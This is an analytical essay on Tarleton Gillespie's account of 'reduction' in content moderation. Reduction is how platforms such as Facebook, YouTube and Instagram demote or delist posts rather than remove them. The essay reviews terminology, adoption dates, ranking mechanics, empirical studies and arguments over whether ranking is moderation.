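# Tarleton Gillespie on reduced recommendation as content moderation

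## What Gillespie means by reduction

The communication scholar Tarleton Gillespie uses the term "reduction" for when a social media company leaves a post up but has its recommender system show it to fewer people. A recommender system is the software that chooses and orders what each user sees in a feed, search results or a queue of suggested videos. Companies such as Facebook, YouTube and TikTok can use reduction when they would rather not delete a post. Most public argument about content moderation, the work of restricting what users post, is about removal, which means deleting a post or suspending the account behind it.

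Gillespie works at Microsoft Research, holds an affiliated post at Cornell University, and wrote *Custodians of the Internet* (2018), a book on how platforms moderate. He set out the idea in two essays in 2022. *Do Not Recommend?* appeared in Social Media + Society in August, and a shorter companion, *Reduction / Borderline Content / Shadowbanning*, appeared in the Yale Journal of Law & Technology. He argues that the definition of content moderation should be broadened to include reduction, and that reduction is not a separate matter of product design. He says he is not simply asking whether the techniques are good or bad, or how to regulate them, though the Yale essay ends by calling for more openness from platforms and access for independent researchers.

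Facebook's figures suggest why the classification matters. In July 2021 President Biden accused the company of "killing people" by letting vaccine misinformation spread. In a reply that Gillespie quotes early in the Yale essay, Facebook said that since the start of the pandemic it had removed over 18 million instances of COVID-19 misinformation, and had labelled and reduced the visibility of more than 167 million pieces of content that its fact-checkers had debunked. The two counts may use different units, and the larger one combines labelling with reduction, but anyone who looked only at removal would have missed most of what Facebook said it was doing.

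Drawing on the legal scholar Eric Goldman, Gillespie lists six things a platform can do about problematic content:

1. Remove the content, or the user who posted it.
2. Keep it from some users some of the time, with age barriers, blocks on particular countries or temporary holds.
3. Attach a fact-checking label or a warning screen.
4. Discourage people from making it, by cutting off their advertising income or counting strikes against them.
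5. Answer it with counter-speech, and model the behaviour the platform would prefer.
6. Reduce its visibility or reach.

Under the sixth remedy, the item stays on the site, and users who can find it directly may still watch it, comment on it and forward it. The platform limits how it offers the item in recommendations, search results, ranked feeds and the "up next" queue. It can demote the item, ranking it lower than it would otherwise stand, or delist it, leaving it out of a feature altogether. The platform usually identifies these items with a classifier, a machine-learning model that estimates whether an item belongs to some category. Reduction can resemble the age barriers and country blocks in the list, because a platform may stop recommending a video to teenagers only, say, or in one region only. But an age barrier stops teenagers from opening the video, while reduction still lets them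 open it if they come across it some other way.

Reduction depends on a distinction between hosting and recommending, or in Gillespie's words, "between archive and algorithm". YouTube made this distinction in January 2019 in *Continuing our work to improve recommendations on YouTube*, which said the change would affect only which videos the site recommended, "not whether a video is available on YouTube". Affected videos could still appear in search results and in recommendations to a channel's subscribers.

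Facebook and Instagram have used a related distinction, between posts from accounts a user follows and posts from strangers. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, explained the reasoning in *Shedding More Light on How Instagram Works* (2021). He wrote that if a friend shares something offensive and you see it in your feed, "that's between you and your friend". He considered it a different situation when something offensive appears in Explore, the page where Instagram suggests posts from people the user doesn't follow, so Instagram applies stricter rules there. But the same post says that Instagram also ranks misinformation lower in the main feed, where most posts come from accounts the user chose. Instagram therefore applies reduction more widely than the argument about strangers would justify. Gillespie's distinction fits this practice better, because the platform arranges a ranked feed regardless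 of who wrote the posts.

### Borderline content, shadowbanning, suppression

In 2022 the industry had no settled term for the practice. Gillespie thought this was significant because platforms had reason to avoid scrutiny of it. Three names were in use, and he had reservations about each.

YouTube and Facebook use the phrase "borderline content" for material that comes close to breaking their rules but does not. Gillespie criticises the phrase, mostly in the Yale essay. He argues that the metaphor places complicated social behaviour on a single line from acceptable to unacceptable, with a rule dividing it cleanly. It also makes reduction sound like something just short of removal, when he thinks it has more in common with everyday decisions about what to emphasise. He wants to count reduction as moderation, but he also wants moderation to cover much more than removal, and the phrase works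 against that by tying reduction to removal.

Gillespie gives more weight to the connotations of "borderline". Scholars of state borders describe them as unstable places where governments exercise power over the people who live there, and he thinks the platforms' casual use of the word treats an artificial line as a natural one. The word also recalls "borderline personality disorder", a diagnosis that some in psychology and psychiatry have begun to abandon as inaccurate and pejorative. A reader who only wants an accurate term may object more strongly to the faulty metaphor. Facebook's published list of what it demotes includes clickbait, contest giveaways and recycled posts, which are perhaps low-quality but don't come close to breaking a rule against hate speech or terrorism.

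The term "shadowbanning" comes from users. On early bulletin boards, it meant that a moderator made an offending user invisible to everyone else while everything seemed to work normally for the offender. Only the lack of replies might reveal it. Platforms today mostly do something milder, such as recommending a post less, showing it only to followers, or limiting it for a short time. People call that shadowbanning too, and Gillespie grants that this makes sense, since the platform acts without the user's knowledge. He worries that a company can then truthfully deny shadowbanning by using the word in its older sense.

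Twitter's denial in July 2018 shows how this works. According to ITPro's report *Twitter: 'We do not shadow ban'*, Vice News had written that some prominent Republicans did not show up in Twitter's automatic search results, and President Trump had complained. Two Twitter executives replied in a blog post, quoted in *Twitter and Shadow Banning* (2018). They denied shadowbanning, which they defined as deliberately making someone's content undiscoverable to everyone except its author, without the author's knowledge. A few sentences later they wrote, "We do rank tweets and search results." Both statements can be true, and a user whose posts had sunk in the rankings would have learned nothing from the denial.

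Gillespie credits the point about terminology to Kelley Cotter, who studied the same dispute among Instagram influencers. In her doctoral dissertation, *Critical Algorithmic Literacy* (2020), Cotter found that about half of the influencers she interviewed believed shadowbanning was real, and many said they had experienced it. Mosseri said at the time, "Shadowbanning is not a thing." He added that followers could still see a user's photos in their feeds and that nobody had a guaranteed place in Explore. Cotter accepts that all of this was true, but notes that it did not rule out that Instagram might demote an account for behaving like a bot, and that it omitted the fact that using certain restricted hashtags would shrink a post's audience. She suggests that the dispute was partly "a debate over semantics" that Instagram had little incentive to clear up.

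She calls the company's conduct black-box gaslighting, where a platform uses its authority as the expert on its own algorithms to make users doubt what they have seen. She developed the idea in *Shadowbanning is not a thing* (2021), the article Gillespie cites, which draws on 17 interviews and on posts and videos from the influencer community. By June 2021 Mosseri had softened his position, calling shadowbanning "a broad term" for many different experiences and conceding that Instagram had not done enough to explain what it would and would not recommend.

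People have continued to use "shadowbanning" as loosely as Gillespie feared. In *Sexy jail and performative transparency*, a survey of 100 people who post pole-dancing content, Are (2026) uses the word when Instagram hides posts and accounts or doesn't recommend them. But when X, formerly Twitter, announced in 2023 that it might exclude whole accounts from its main timelines, trends and search results, a Fortune journalist with no stake in the matter cited Twitter's old, narrow definition and told readers that limiting visibility "isn't actually shadowbanning" (Fortune, 2023).

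Gillespie says much less about "suppression". He finds both it and "shadowbanning" more compelling than "borderline", but worries that both terms help platforms dodge criticism. He offers no separate argument against "suppression", and the worry fits it less well because the word never had a narrow technical meaning that a company could use as a defense.

Gillespie chooses "reduction" because some platforms already use the word, because it covers more techniques than "shadowbanning", and because it pairs with "amplification", the charge that recommender systems spread harmful material. If platforms amplify, perhaps they can or should also reduce. The term has drawbacks he does not dwell on. It is a mild word that comes from the companies themselves, and it suggests that a post has a normal level of reach, which he doubts exists.

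### Which companies adopted it, and when

Reduction became public policy at the large platforms over about three years. The dates below come from Gillespie's account.

| Date | Company | Policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2018 | Facebook | Lower ranking in News Feed for clickbait, sensationalism and other "problematic" posts within the rules |
| November 2018 | Facebook | Less distribution for borderline content |
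| January 2019 | YouTube | Fewer recommendations of borderline videos and harmful misinformation |
| December 2019 | LinkedIn | Rewritten rules that mention limiting the visibility of content |
| July 2020 | Twitter | Reduced visibility for tweets carrying a label for misleading COVID-19 claims |
| August 2020 | Facebook | Guidelines on what it will not recommend |
| About December 2020 | TikTok | Guidelines that mention limiting distribution and redirecting searches |
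| July 2021 | Instagram | A "sensitive content control" for users |

These are the dates when the platforms disclosed the practice, which began earlier. The source for May 2018 is *The Three-Part Recipe for Cleaning up Your News Feed* (Lyons, 2018), written by a Facebook product manager, which describes three responses to bad content: remove it, reduce its spread, or inform people about it. Facebook said in *People, Publishers, the Community* (2019) that it had followed this strategy since 2016, and Gillespie found a passing reference to demoting hoaxes in a Facebook post from January 2015. YouTube had also been using reduction for some months before announcing it.

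The two essays give different dates for when Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced the policy. The Yale essay says May 2018, while the Social Media + Society essay puts his statement about six months after the May post. Bloomberg News' *Facebook changes algorithm to reduce viral posts* (2018) confirms the later date. Zuckerberg told reporters on 15 November that people engage more with content as it gets closer to what Facebook prohibits, and that Facebook would now distribute such content less. Gillespie also says Instagram adopted the policy in May 2018, but the TechCrunch report he cites for this is from April 2019.

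YouTube presented its change as another improvement in recommendation quality, following earlier work against clickbait and repetitive suggestions. It said the change would affect less than one percent of the videos on the site and begin in the United States. Later that year, "reduce" became one of the company's "Four Rs", along with "remove", "raise" and "reward".

In July 2021, Instagram began letting users choose how much sensitive content they saw in Explore. They could allow it, limit it, or limit it even more, and "limit" was the default. Gillespie infers that Instagram must already have been reducing such content for everyone. The inference is sound, and it has support from the month before, when Mosseri wrote in a post that Explore avoids potentially upsetting or sensitive posts.

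Twitter, LinkedIn and TikTok disclosed less, often no more than a sentence or two inside a longer document. Their policies also go beyond Gillespie's initial description of reduction as a response to content "not quite bad enough to remove". LinkedIn says it may limit the visibility of content that violates its rules, which makes reduction a lighter penalty for an actual offence. TikTok's guidelines mention spam, and also videos still under review, on which the company has presumably not yet decided. Like YouTube's, these policies leave the item up and recommend it less, though the reasons vary.

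### Two hard cases

Gillespie says that other practices bear "at least a family resemblance" to reduction, depending on how broadly one defines it. Two of his examples are borderline cases.

Reddit, a site made up of user-run forums called subreddits, can quarantine an entire subreddit. Its posts then disappear from search results and recommendations across the site, and from the front page for anyone who does not already subscribe. This delisting fits the definition of reduction. Gillespie notes in the Yale essay that a visitor to the subreddit also meets a warning page and must opt in, and that the subreddit can earn no revenue. A quarantine therefore combines three of his six remedies, one of which is reduction. Reddit is also much more open about reduction than YouTube or Facebook, which shows that reduction does not require the secrecy essential to shadowbanning. Even so, a user who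 never visits the subreddit may not know why its posts no longer reach the front page.

Tumblr, a blogging site, allowed pornography until 2018. Users could post explicit images and tag them "#porn", but searches for "#porn" returned no results. Gillespie counts this as a relative of reduction because Tumblr kept the images up but declined to offer them. It is a more distant relative because Tumblr blocked a search term without judging any particular post, so the block would have missed explicit images with harmless tags and caught harmless images tagged "#porn". The essay's abstract describes a narrower practice, in which platforms use classifiers to identify items and then demote them. Tumblr's blocked searches don't fit that description, but they do fit the broader idea of hosting something while declining to offer it.

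The Tumblr case also casts some doubt on the claim that reduced content remains available to anyone who looks for it, because most people look by searching. YouTube left borderline videos in its search results, so a determined viewer could find them by typing a few words. On Tumblr, a person had to already know the right blog or guess a tag that Tumblr had not blocked. Both approaches count as reduction in the broad sense, but they leave a post with very different chances of finding an audience.

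### What the account rests on

Gillespie's evidence comes from company policies, corporate announcements and some technical literature from universities and industry. He also drew on conversations with a dozen or more employees of five major platforms, who worked in Trust & Safety (the industry's name for the teams that handle moderation) and adjacent areas. He reports that whenever he called a conversation a research interview, the other side tended to want a non-disclosure agreement, which he thought would keep him from writing frankly later. So he held no formal interviews and promised to treat the conversations as background. When he learned a detail in confidence, he looked for a published source to cite. He left out anything he could not source this way, though he says it still informed his argument.

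Readers can therefore check the chronology and the wording of the policies, which are enough to support most of his definition, but not who the employees were, which five companies they worked for, or what they said. This matters most for his account of why companies prefer reducing to removing, which he partly attributes to these conversations. Gillespie acknowledges that another researcher might not have been able to have the same conversations, and he suspects that his questions served the companies as free consulting.

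He also works for Microsoft Research, part of Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, one of the platforms he discusses. The essay gives his affiliation, mentions that he is employed by a technology company, and declares no potential conflicts of interest. His few sentences on LinkedIn show no obvious favour, since he groups it with the companies that have said least about what they do, but readers cannot tell whether LinkedIn was among the five.

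## How platforms reduce reach and what this changes

From far more posts than anyone could look at, a recommender system gathers a few hundred candidates for a user, scores each one, lowers the scores of items the platform wants less of, and shows the highest-scoring ones. For the gathering and scoring, Gillespie relies on an account that YouTube's engineers published in 2016. YouTube's software first quickly picks out videos that are popular at the moment or resemble what the viewer has watched before. It then ranks only those, because ranking every video on the site for every visit would take too long.

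The scores mostly reflect predicted engagement, meaning how likely the user is to watch, like, comment on or share an item. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, explains that most large platforms predict this from how similar users engaged with similar posts. YouTube predicts how long someone will watch, while Facebook has combined likes, reactions, comments and reshares into a weighted score. Items lower in the list are less likely to be seen because people stop scrolling. Narayanan cites Instagram's figure that users in 2016 saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds.

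Facebook's penalties come from separate software. In *An end to shadow banning?* (2023), the legal scholar Paddy Leerssen distinguishes the parts of the system that produce relevance scores from the "integrity processes", which test posts for things like spam and borderline content and can only lower a score. He places these processes after the scoring. Facebook staff members Lada, Wang and Yan described a slightly different order in *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (January 2021). The system collected more than a thousand posts per user and ran integrity processes on all of them, they wrote, and a lightweight model then cut the pool to about 500 before the main scoring. Both accounts could be right if Facebook identifies problem posts early and lowers their scores later.

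The order of the steps has not changed much since. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, last updated in June 2026, still puts the integrity processes alongside the selection of about 500 posts, before the main predictions. In a longer description of the feed, Meta says it combines predictions that a post is problematic with all its other predictions to produce the final ranking. It also counts some predicted reactions against a post, such as the chance that the user will hide or report it.

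### Three forms of reduction

Gillespie describes three ways to reduce an item, which act at different steps:

1. Do not recommend at all. The platform leaves the item out when it gathers candidates. The item never gets a score, and the user won't reach it however far they scroll.
2. Do not recommend as much. The item is among the candidates, but a penalty lowers its rank. It may still appear, even near the top, if it suits the user well enough.
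3. Do not recommend to some. The platform does either of the above for certain users only, depending on their age, region, stated preferences or past behaviour. This can happen at the gathering step or the penalty step.

In 2022 Gillespie inferred from a remark by the Facebook executive Nick Clegg that Facebook reduced posts' reach by ranking them lower, though he questioned how careful the remark was. Meta's 2026 descriptions show that Facebook uses both lower ranking and exclusion. For posts from accounts the user does not follow, Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* leaves out anything that goes against the company's recommendation guidelines. For posts from friends, groups and followed pages, Facebook leaves out only what it has flagged for breaking its main rules, and ranks other problematic posts lower. The same post can therefore be ranked lower for the author's friends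 and left out of strangers' recommendations.

Facebook has also moved towards reducing the visibility of content for some users only. In October 2023, Meta dropped its general guideline on borderline content because it now took "a personalized ranking approach", according to the change log in its *Content Distribution Guidelines*. Meta's *Types of Content We Demote*, updated in July 2025, says Facebook makes content such as sexually suggestive photos, profanity, borderline hate speech and gore less visible to people who prefer not to see it.

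Facebook's list of things it demotes for everyone has meanwhile become shorter. In June 2023 Meta stopped demoting borderline vaccine content, and in July 2025 it deleted fourteen guidelines, including those on sensationalist health claims, unoriginal news articles and posts by repeat offenders. When Meta deleted guidelines in earlier years, it usually explained that it no longer demoted the content. In 2025 it gave no reason for deleting thirteen of the fourteen, so it is unclear whether Facebook stopped demoting these things or only stopped listing them.

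### Two invented examples

Suppose a system has scored three posts for one user at 90, 60 and 50. The platform considers the first post borderline and halves its score to 45, which moves it from first place to last. A second user has watched and shared a lot of similar material, so the borderline post scores 140 for her, while the other two still score 60 and 50. Halving the borderline post's score to 70 still leaves it in first place.

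A penalty like this has the least effect on the users predicted to be most interested in the post. That is fine if the platform wants to spare users who never asked for such posts, but it works much less well if the worry is that committed followers of a conspiracy theory will see more of it. Leaving the post out of the candidates would affect both groups equally.

The other example, also with made-up numbers, is about spread. A post has 1,000 initial viewers, and each viewer brings in 0.9 more on average, by sharing the post or by engaging with it so that the system recommends it to others. The first 1,000 bring in 900, who bring in 810, and so on, for a total of 1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 10,000 viewers. If the platform cuts the spread by 20%, each viewer brings in 0.72 more on average, and the total falls by 64%, to 1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.72), or about 3,570.

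A slow-spreading post would lose much less of its audience. If each viewer initially brought in only 0.5 more viewers on average, the same 20% cut would shrink the audience from 2,000 to about 1,670, a loss of 17%.

Narayanan ran a simulation in which he lowered the chance that users would see a post in their feeds. A 10% cut hardly changed the post's reach, but a 20% cut reduced it tenfold, so that the post reached only the poster's immediate network. He says the specific numbers are unimportant, and that the effect of demotion can be unpredictable and sometimes drastic. An engineer who sets a penalty may therefore have little idea how many viewers a given post will lose.

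### How classifiers learn what to reduce

A platform has to find a post before it can penalise it. People rate a sample of posts, and engineers use the ratings to train a classifier that can make similar judgements about millions of others. According to Gillespie, YouTube and Facebook did this differently.

YouTube built a separate classifier for borderline content and harmful misinformation. In *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* (December 2019), YouTube said that up to nine outside evaluators gave opinions on each video in the training process, and that medical doctors helped judge videos about specific treatments. The models learned from the evaluators' consensus. Gillespie, citing a 2020 Wired article, adds that these raters had more time per video than is usual in moderation work and that YouTube encouraged them to look things up. They used the manual Google uses for rating search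 results. YouTube's help page *External evaluators and recommendations* describes them as a different group from the reviewers who remove videos.

Gillespie writes that Facebook "seems to use" the classifiers it already had for removal. It removes posts with high scores and may reduce the reach of posts that score a little lower. His source is an answer Neil Potts, a Facebook vice president, gave him at a law school event in October 2020. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022), which appeared soon after his essay, provides better evidence. It describes a classifier for violence and incitement that Facebook used on comments in the summer of 2022. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold and deleted those that scored above a higher one.

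One drawback of reusing a removal classifier is that its score estimates how likely a post is to break a rule, not how bad the post is. A middling score could belong to a post that is unpleasant but clearly allowed, or to one that the classifier can't identify as either a serious threat or a joke. Only the first is borderline as platforms use the word. YouTube avoided some of this confusion by having people rate videos specifically for the borderline category.

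Facebook now has a policy for uncertain cases, Meta's *Content Likely Violating our Community Standards*. Under this policy, Facebook demotes posts that its systems predict break the rules on hate speech, bullying, scams and other subjects, and removes them if it confirms the violation. The size of a demotion can depend on the system's confidence in its prediction. Meta's 2026 descriptions don't identify the classifiers behind the integrity processes, but the company lists a likely rule violation among the signals it uses in ranking, which would fit with continued reuse of classifiers.

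### YouTube's 70% claim

In the same December 2019 post, YouTube reported that it had made more than 30 changes since January to reduce recommendations of borderline content and harmful misinformation. It said these changes cut US watch time of this content from recommendations to people who did not subscribe to the channel by an average of 70%. According to a footnote, YouTube compared a 28-day average from September and October 2019 with the level in January, when it first took action. The company said all such content made up a fraction of 1% of US viewing, less than meditation videos.

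Gillespie cites the researcher Becca Lewis's objection that claims like YouTube's 70% figure are nearly impossible to confirm. The borderline category includes only the videos that YouTube itself identifies as borderline. If the classifier misses a conspiracy video, YouTube will not demote it and presumably will not count its watch time either. The figure could therefore be accurate for the videos YouTube caught but leave out the ones it missed.

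A YouTube spokesperson told Gizmodo, "We don't determine what is borderline under our policies", and said the company relied on outside evaluators and experts. Lewis's objection still largely applies, because those evaluators use Google's guidelines and YouTube's models extend their ratings to the rest of the site.

The comparison also has no control group, and it leaves out search, subscriptions and links from other sites, where some of the lost viewing may have gone. Watch time from recommendations very likely fell at least a little after YouTube stopped recommending the videos, but outsiders have had to take the size of the drop on trust.

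### The Facebook comment study

YouTube's figure measures what people watched. Horta Ribeiro and his co-authors, one of whom worked at Meta, studied whether moderation changes what people write. They used 412 million public comments by 1.3 million adult US users from June to August 2022.

Comments that score just above either of the two thresholds are much like comments that score just below it, but Facebook usually acts only on those above it, so the researchers could compare what happened after each. This regression discontinuity design comes close to a randomised experiment for comments near a threshold.

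Deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking, including by other participants, in threads that had 20 or fewer comments at the time. In longer threads the effect was not statistically significant. People whose comments Facebook deleted also broke the rules less often afterwards, and this effect lasted. They commented less too, but only at first. Hiding a comment had small, statistically insignificant effects on its author and the thread.

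The study did not compare removal and reduction on equal terms, so its results don't establish that removal works and reduction doesn't. Facebook deleted comments with higher scores than the ones it hid, so the two results come from different kinds of comment. Deletion also came with a warning, and with a one-day suspension for some repeat offenders. People whose comments were hidden got no warning. The warning may explain much of deletion's effect.

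### The Nextdoor trials

*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours who join under their real names and addresses. Nextdoor built the filters and supplied the data, and the researchers kept control of the analysis. In each trial, half the members saw a filtered version of the site and the other half saw everything.

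| | 2022 trial | 2023–24 trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Content filtered | Comments in threads | Posts and comments in the newsfeed |
| How the filter chose | A member's report plus a model's score | An automatic "toxicity" score soon after posting |
| Main analysis period after enrolment | 30 days | 60 days |
| Change in offensive views | Comments down 12% | Posts down 95% |
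| Other measures that changed significantly | 0 of 11 | 1 of 13 |

The 2022 filter achieved so little because it acted only after someone reported a comment, when many people had already read it. Nextdoor used Perspective, a free tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores text for rudeness and disrespect, for the later trial. Neither filter significantly changed how often members visited, how much they read or posted, or how many offensive posts and comments they wrote, but the average toxicity of the comments they saw fell slightly.

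Grüning and Katsaros argue that the second trial rules out the obvious explanation for the first trial's result, that the filter was too weak. Their averages weaken this argument. In the second trial, members without the filter saw an average of only 0.085 offensive posts after enrolment, out of about 148 posts, or roughly one in 1,750. The filter spared the average member about 0.25 offensive posts and comments combined, compared with about 0.28 offensive comments for the 2022 filter. The trials defined "offensive" differently, so the comparison is rough, but the second filter seems to have removed a far larger share of a much smaller amount of offensive content. However, Grüning and Katsaros also found no change in visits, reading or posting among members who had seen offensive content before the trial.

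This is partly good news for the platforms, because there was no sign here that filtering drove users away, as a company might fear.

The researchers suggest that filtering fails to change behaviour because it happens without notice, whereas removal on Facebook came with one. They expect that telling authors about the filter would lead to less offensive content, but they did not test this. Their trials could not show much about how authors respond to losing an audience, because Nextdoor randomised who saw the filtered site, not whose posts it filtered. An offensive post lost the same readers whether its author was in the test group or the control group. The null result on offensive posting therefore shows that seeing slightly less offensive content did not make people write less of it. Of these studies, only the one on Facebook followed authors whose own comments the platform had hidden.

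That gap matters for Zuckerberg's borderline policy. In a passage Gillespie quotes, Zuckerberg presented the policy as the answer to an "incentive problem". For this to work, authors would have to notice that borderline posts do badly and then change what they write. The Facebook result is mildly discouraging, but it covers one kind of comment over a few weeks, and authors might need longer to notice.

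All of this evidence on behaviour comes from offensive or threatening posts and comments. Reducing the reach of health misinformation and conspiracy videos, YouTube's main targets, could have different effects, because the concern there is what viewers come to believe, and none of these studies measured beliefs. Both platforms also hid the content by default, which is closer to not recommending it at all than to ranking it lower. A demoted post can still reach the users predicted to be most interested in it, like the second user in the invented example, and neither study tested what happens then.

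## Why Gillespie counts reduction as moderation

Facebook could delete any post it considers bad enough to keep out of most people's feeds. Platforms write their own rules and change them often, so when too much harmful material barely complies with a rule, they can tighten the rule and remove the material. Gillespie asks why they so often recommend it less instead. He goes through the reasons the companies gave in public and adds some they were less likely to mention.

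Facebook gave three reasons for reducing the reach of some posts. In May 2018 it said that users did not want to see things like clickbait and sensationalism, without explaining how it knew. That November, Zuckerberg claimed that engagement rises as posts get closer to breaking the rules. In August 2020, Facebook added that posts it recommends should meet a higher standard than posts from accounts a user has chosen to follow. The first two reasons are consistent only if Facebook trusts what people say about a post more than how they engage with it, but its ranking relied mostly on engagement.

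YouTube spoke more about its responsibility to the public. Gillespie cites a Wired report that YouTube had redesigned its recommendations to increase watch time, and that by 2016 they accounted for 70% of watch time on the site. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called YouTube "the great radicalizer" for suggesting ever more extreme videos. When the company announced its policy on borderline content in January 2019, it said it was balancing free speech against its responsibility to users. Gillespie does not decide whether YouTube acted out of conscience or to quiet its critics.

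### Zuckerberg's engagement claim

Of these reasons, only Zuckerberg's explains why stricter rules would not work. He wrote that Facebook's research suggested people engage more with content that comes close to breaking the rules, "no matter where we draw the lines for what is allowed", even when they say afterwards that they didn't like it. If so, people who post for attention will post whatever the rules barely allow, and a stricter rule will only change what that is. Zuckerberg's answer was to reduce the distribution of posts the closer they come to breaking the rules, which takes away the incentive to post them. He illustrated this with two charts, which Gillespie says look mathematical but aren't.

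Gillespie calls this "a very specific theory of culture and taste" and doubts that it is correct. He also thinks it is convenient for Facebook. If people are naturally drawn to whatever is nearly forbidden, the company can present itself as coping with human nature and avoid asking how much its own ranking encouraged that attraction.

Gillespie offers no evidence against the theory, but even if Zuckerberg's observation is right, Zuckerberg's conclusion doesn't follow from it. Suppose each post is rated from 0 to 10 for how provocative it is, and its engagement equals that rating. With the line at 8, the most engaging post Facebook allows scores just under 8. If Facebook moves the line to 6, the top score falls to just under 6. Engagement is still highest near the line, as Zuckerberg says, but the stricter rule has removed the most provocative posts and made provocation less rewarding. The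 stricter rule would be futile only if engagement near the new line rose to its old height. To find out, Facebook would have to tighten a rule and watch what happened to posts just inside it.

A better argument for reduction, which doesn't depend on the theory of taste, is that removal is all or nothing. A post just inside the rule keeps its whole audience, while a slightly worse one loses all of it. A penalty that grows gradually has no such cutoff for people to aim at, though it is doubtful whether they would notice the penalty.

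### Reasons the companies rarely give

Gillespie also heard what he calls "less noble reasons" in his background conversations with platform employees. The main one is political, since conservative critics complain publicly when a platform removes their posts, and ranking a post lower lets the company avoid "censoring" it. Gillespie adds that a platform can keep earning advertising money and collecting data from the users who seek the material out.

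It isn't clear how much of this Gillespie heard from employees. In the longer essay, he attributes the political reason to his conversations, but writes only that the financial motive is "not difficult to imagine". In the Yale essay, he introduces both reasons as easy to imagine. The revenue motive is plausible but looks like his own inference, and Reddit's quarantines, which cut off a forum's revenue, show that a platform can reduce content's visibility without that motive.

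He also thinks reduction gives companies more flexibility. They can act quickly against a changing conspiracy theory such as QAnon, or against groups promoting anorexia that keep evading the rules, before working out exactly what to prohibit. The Yale essay says that a company that reduces the reach of content without removing it doesn't have to state an explicit policy. That advantage is smaller for Facebook, which has published a list of what it demotes. Reduction is also hard for outsiders to spot, so it attracts less scrutiny.

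The political reason was less of a secret than Gillespie suggests. Leerssen quotes Eric Schmidt of Google saying in 2017 that he wasn't arguing for censorship: "just take it off the page, put it somewhere else". Zuckerberg said in 2018 that reducing the spread of hoaxes would save Facebook from having to be an arbiter of truth. Gillespie's source for the fear of conservative reprisals is a Wall Street Journal report on XCheck, a secret programme that exempted prominent accounts from Facebook's normal moderation. According to Leerssen, XCheck's explicit goal was to avoid mistakes that might cause a scandal. So Facebook worried about complaints from powerful users, but XCheck doesn't show that this worry made Facebook prefer reduction to removal.

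Meta's later behaviour is a harder test. In January 2025, shortly before President Trump returned to office, the company announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. Until then, a post that received a fact-check label also lost reach. Jeff Howard, a political philosopher at University College London, explains in the UCL Uncovering Politics podcast episode *Remove or Reduce?* that Meta stopped demoting fact-checked misinformation in the United States and turned to Community Notes, in which users add corrections to posts. A note does not lower a post's ranking. When Howard spoke, Meta still had a written policy of demoting fact-checked misinformation in other countries. Meta still reduces the reach of some content, as its June 2026 description of the Facebook feed shows.

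Demotion did not protect Meta from charges of political bias, so the company had more reason to drop it. Republicans had complained about Twitter's search rankings as early as 2018, and in February 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into how platforms treat users that covered shadowbanning as well as outright bans. The complaint had political force even though ARTICLE 19 (2025), a free-expression group, told the commission in a submission with the University of California, Irvine School of Law that the evidence did not indicate that moderation specifically limits conservative viewpoints.

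Meta's decision therefore supports Gillespie's view that politics affects what platforms reduce, though the timing alone doesn't prove the motive. It also suggests that reduction protected platforms only temporarily. Reducing content may still be less risky than removing it, which is all Gillespie claimed, but by 2025 many critics treated both as censorship.

### The argument in steps

Gillespie does not set out his case for counting reduction as moderation in numbered premises. This is a reconstruction from the two essays:

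1. When a platform reduces a post, it acts on a judgement that the post is harmful or unworthy of attention.
2. The problems it is trying to address, such as misinformation and hate speech, are ones that content moderation already covers.
3. Reduction limits what people see, and so constrains someone's speech.
4. The division of work between a company's teams does not change what the company is doing to the post.
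5. Reduction is therefore a form of content moderation.

Gillespie says the division between teams matters because it affects how a company understands a problem, who has to approve the work and what solutions it considers. Trust & Safety teams look for what to exclude, while recommendation teams look for what people will enjoy. People working on harm tend to think about victims and perpetrators, while people working on quality tend to think about satisfied customers. But someone whose post is reduced loses their audience whichever team is responsible.

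The argument works well for conspiracy videos and borderline hate speech, but less well for contest giveaways and recycled posts. This is because Facebook says it demotes low-quality material partly because users dislike it, and few people would call that content moderation. Gillespie answers that platforms have long used ranking against spam, duplicates and bots, and that this also constrains someone's speech. That is true, but his answer relies almost entirely on the third premise, which covers much more than spam.

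### Whether all ranking is moderation

Gillespie argues that selecting *for* some content is moderation, just as selecting *out* other content is, because both affect what society pays attention to and takes seriously. He counts it as moderation that Facebook showed less news so that people would see more from friends and family. He says the same of Zuckerberg's announcement, after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, that Facebook would test showing less political content.

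The political example doesn't fit the reconstructed argument very well, because Facebook had not judged each political post harmful. A post about a local council election could lose reach along with one about a stolen presidential election. Gillespie's wider claim has to rest instead on how ranking affects public debate, whatever the company thinks of any particular post.

This makes it hard to say who should be able to complain. A feed ranks some posts above others every time someone opens it. If every lower position is an act of moderation, nearly everyone who posts has a claim to an explanation, and notices sent to everyone about everything would be useless.

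Howard would decide by looking at the platform's reason. He compares ordinary ranking to Netflix recommending horror films to people who like them. Netflix isn't judging the films to be bad when it doesn't recommend them to others. He thinks social media users have a right to know when a platform has demoted their post as harmful, but not when its software has only predicted that others will find the post boring. He suggests that users should at least be able to check a post's status in their settings.

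The distinction is sensible but can be hard to apply. For example, when Facebook shows less gore and sexually suggestive material to people who prefer not to see it, it both judges the content and predicts the viewer's taste.

Leerssen proposes a more technical test, defining demotion as a reduction that a platform makes after its software has scored a post for engagement. The score represents the post's ordinary treatment, and any later penalty counts as moderation. This partly answers Gillespie's objection that a post has no normal reach to compare with, because Facebook should know whether it applied a penalty even if it doesn't know how many people would have seen the post otherwise.

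Facebook's treatment of the "Angry" reaction shows what this definition leaves out. In 2016 Facebook added reactions such as "Haha", "Wow" and "Angry" alongside the Like button, and counted them as stronger engagement than a Like to encourage people to try them. Leerssen, drawing on a Washington Post report, says the company later found that "Angry" reactions correlated strongly with low-quality content and disinformation, and cut the reaction's weight to zero.

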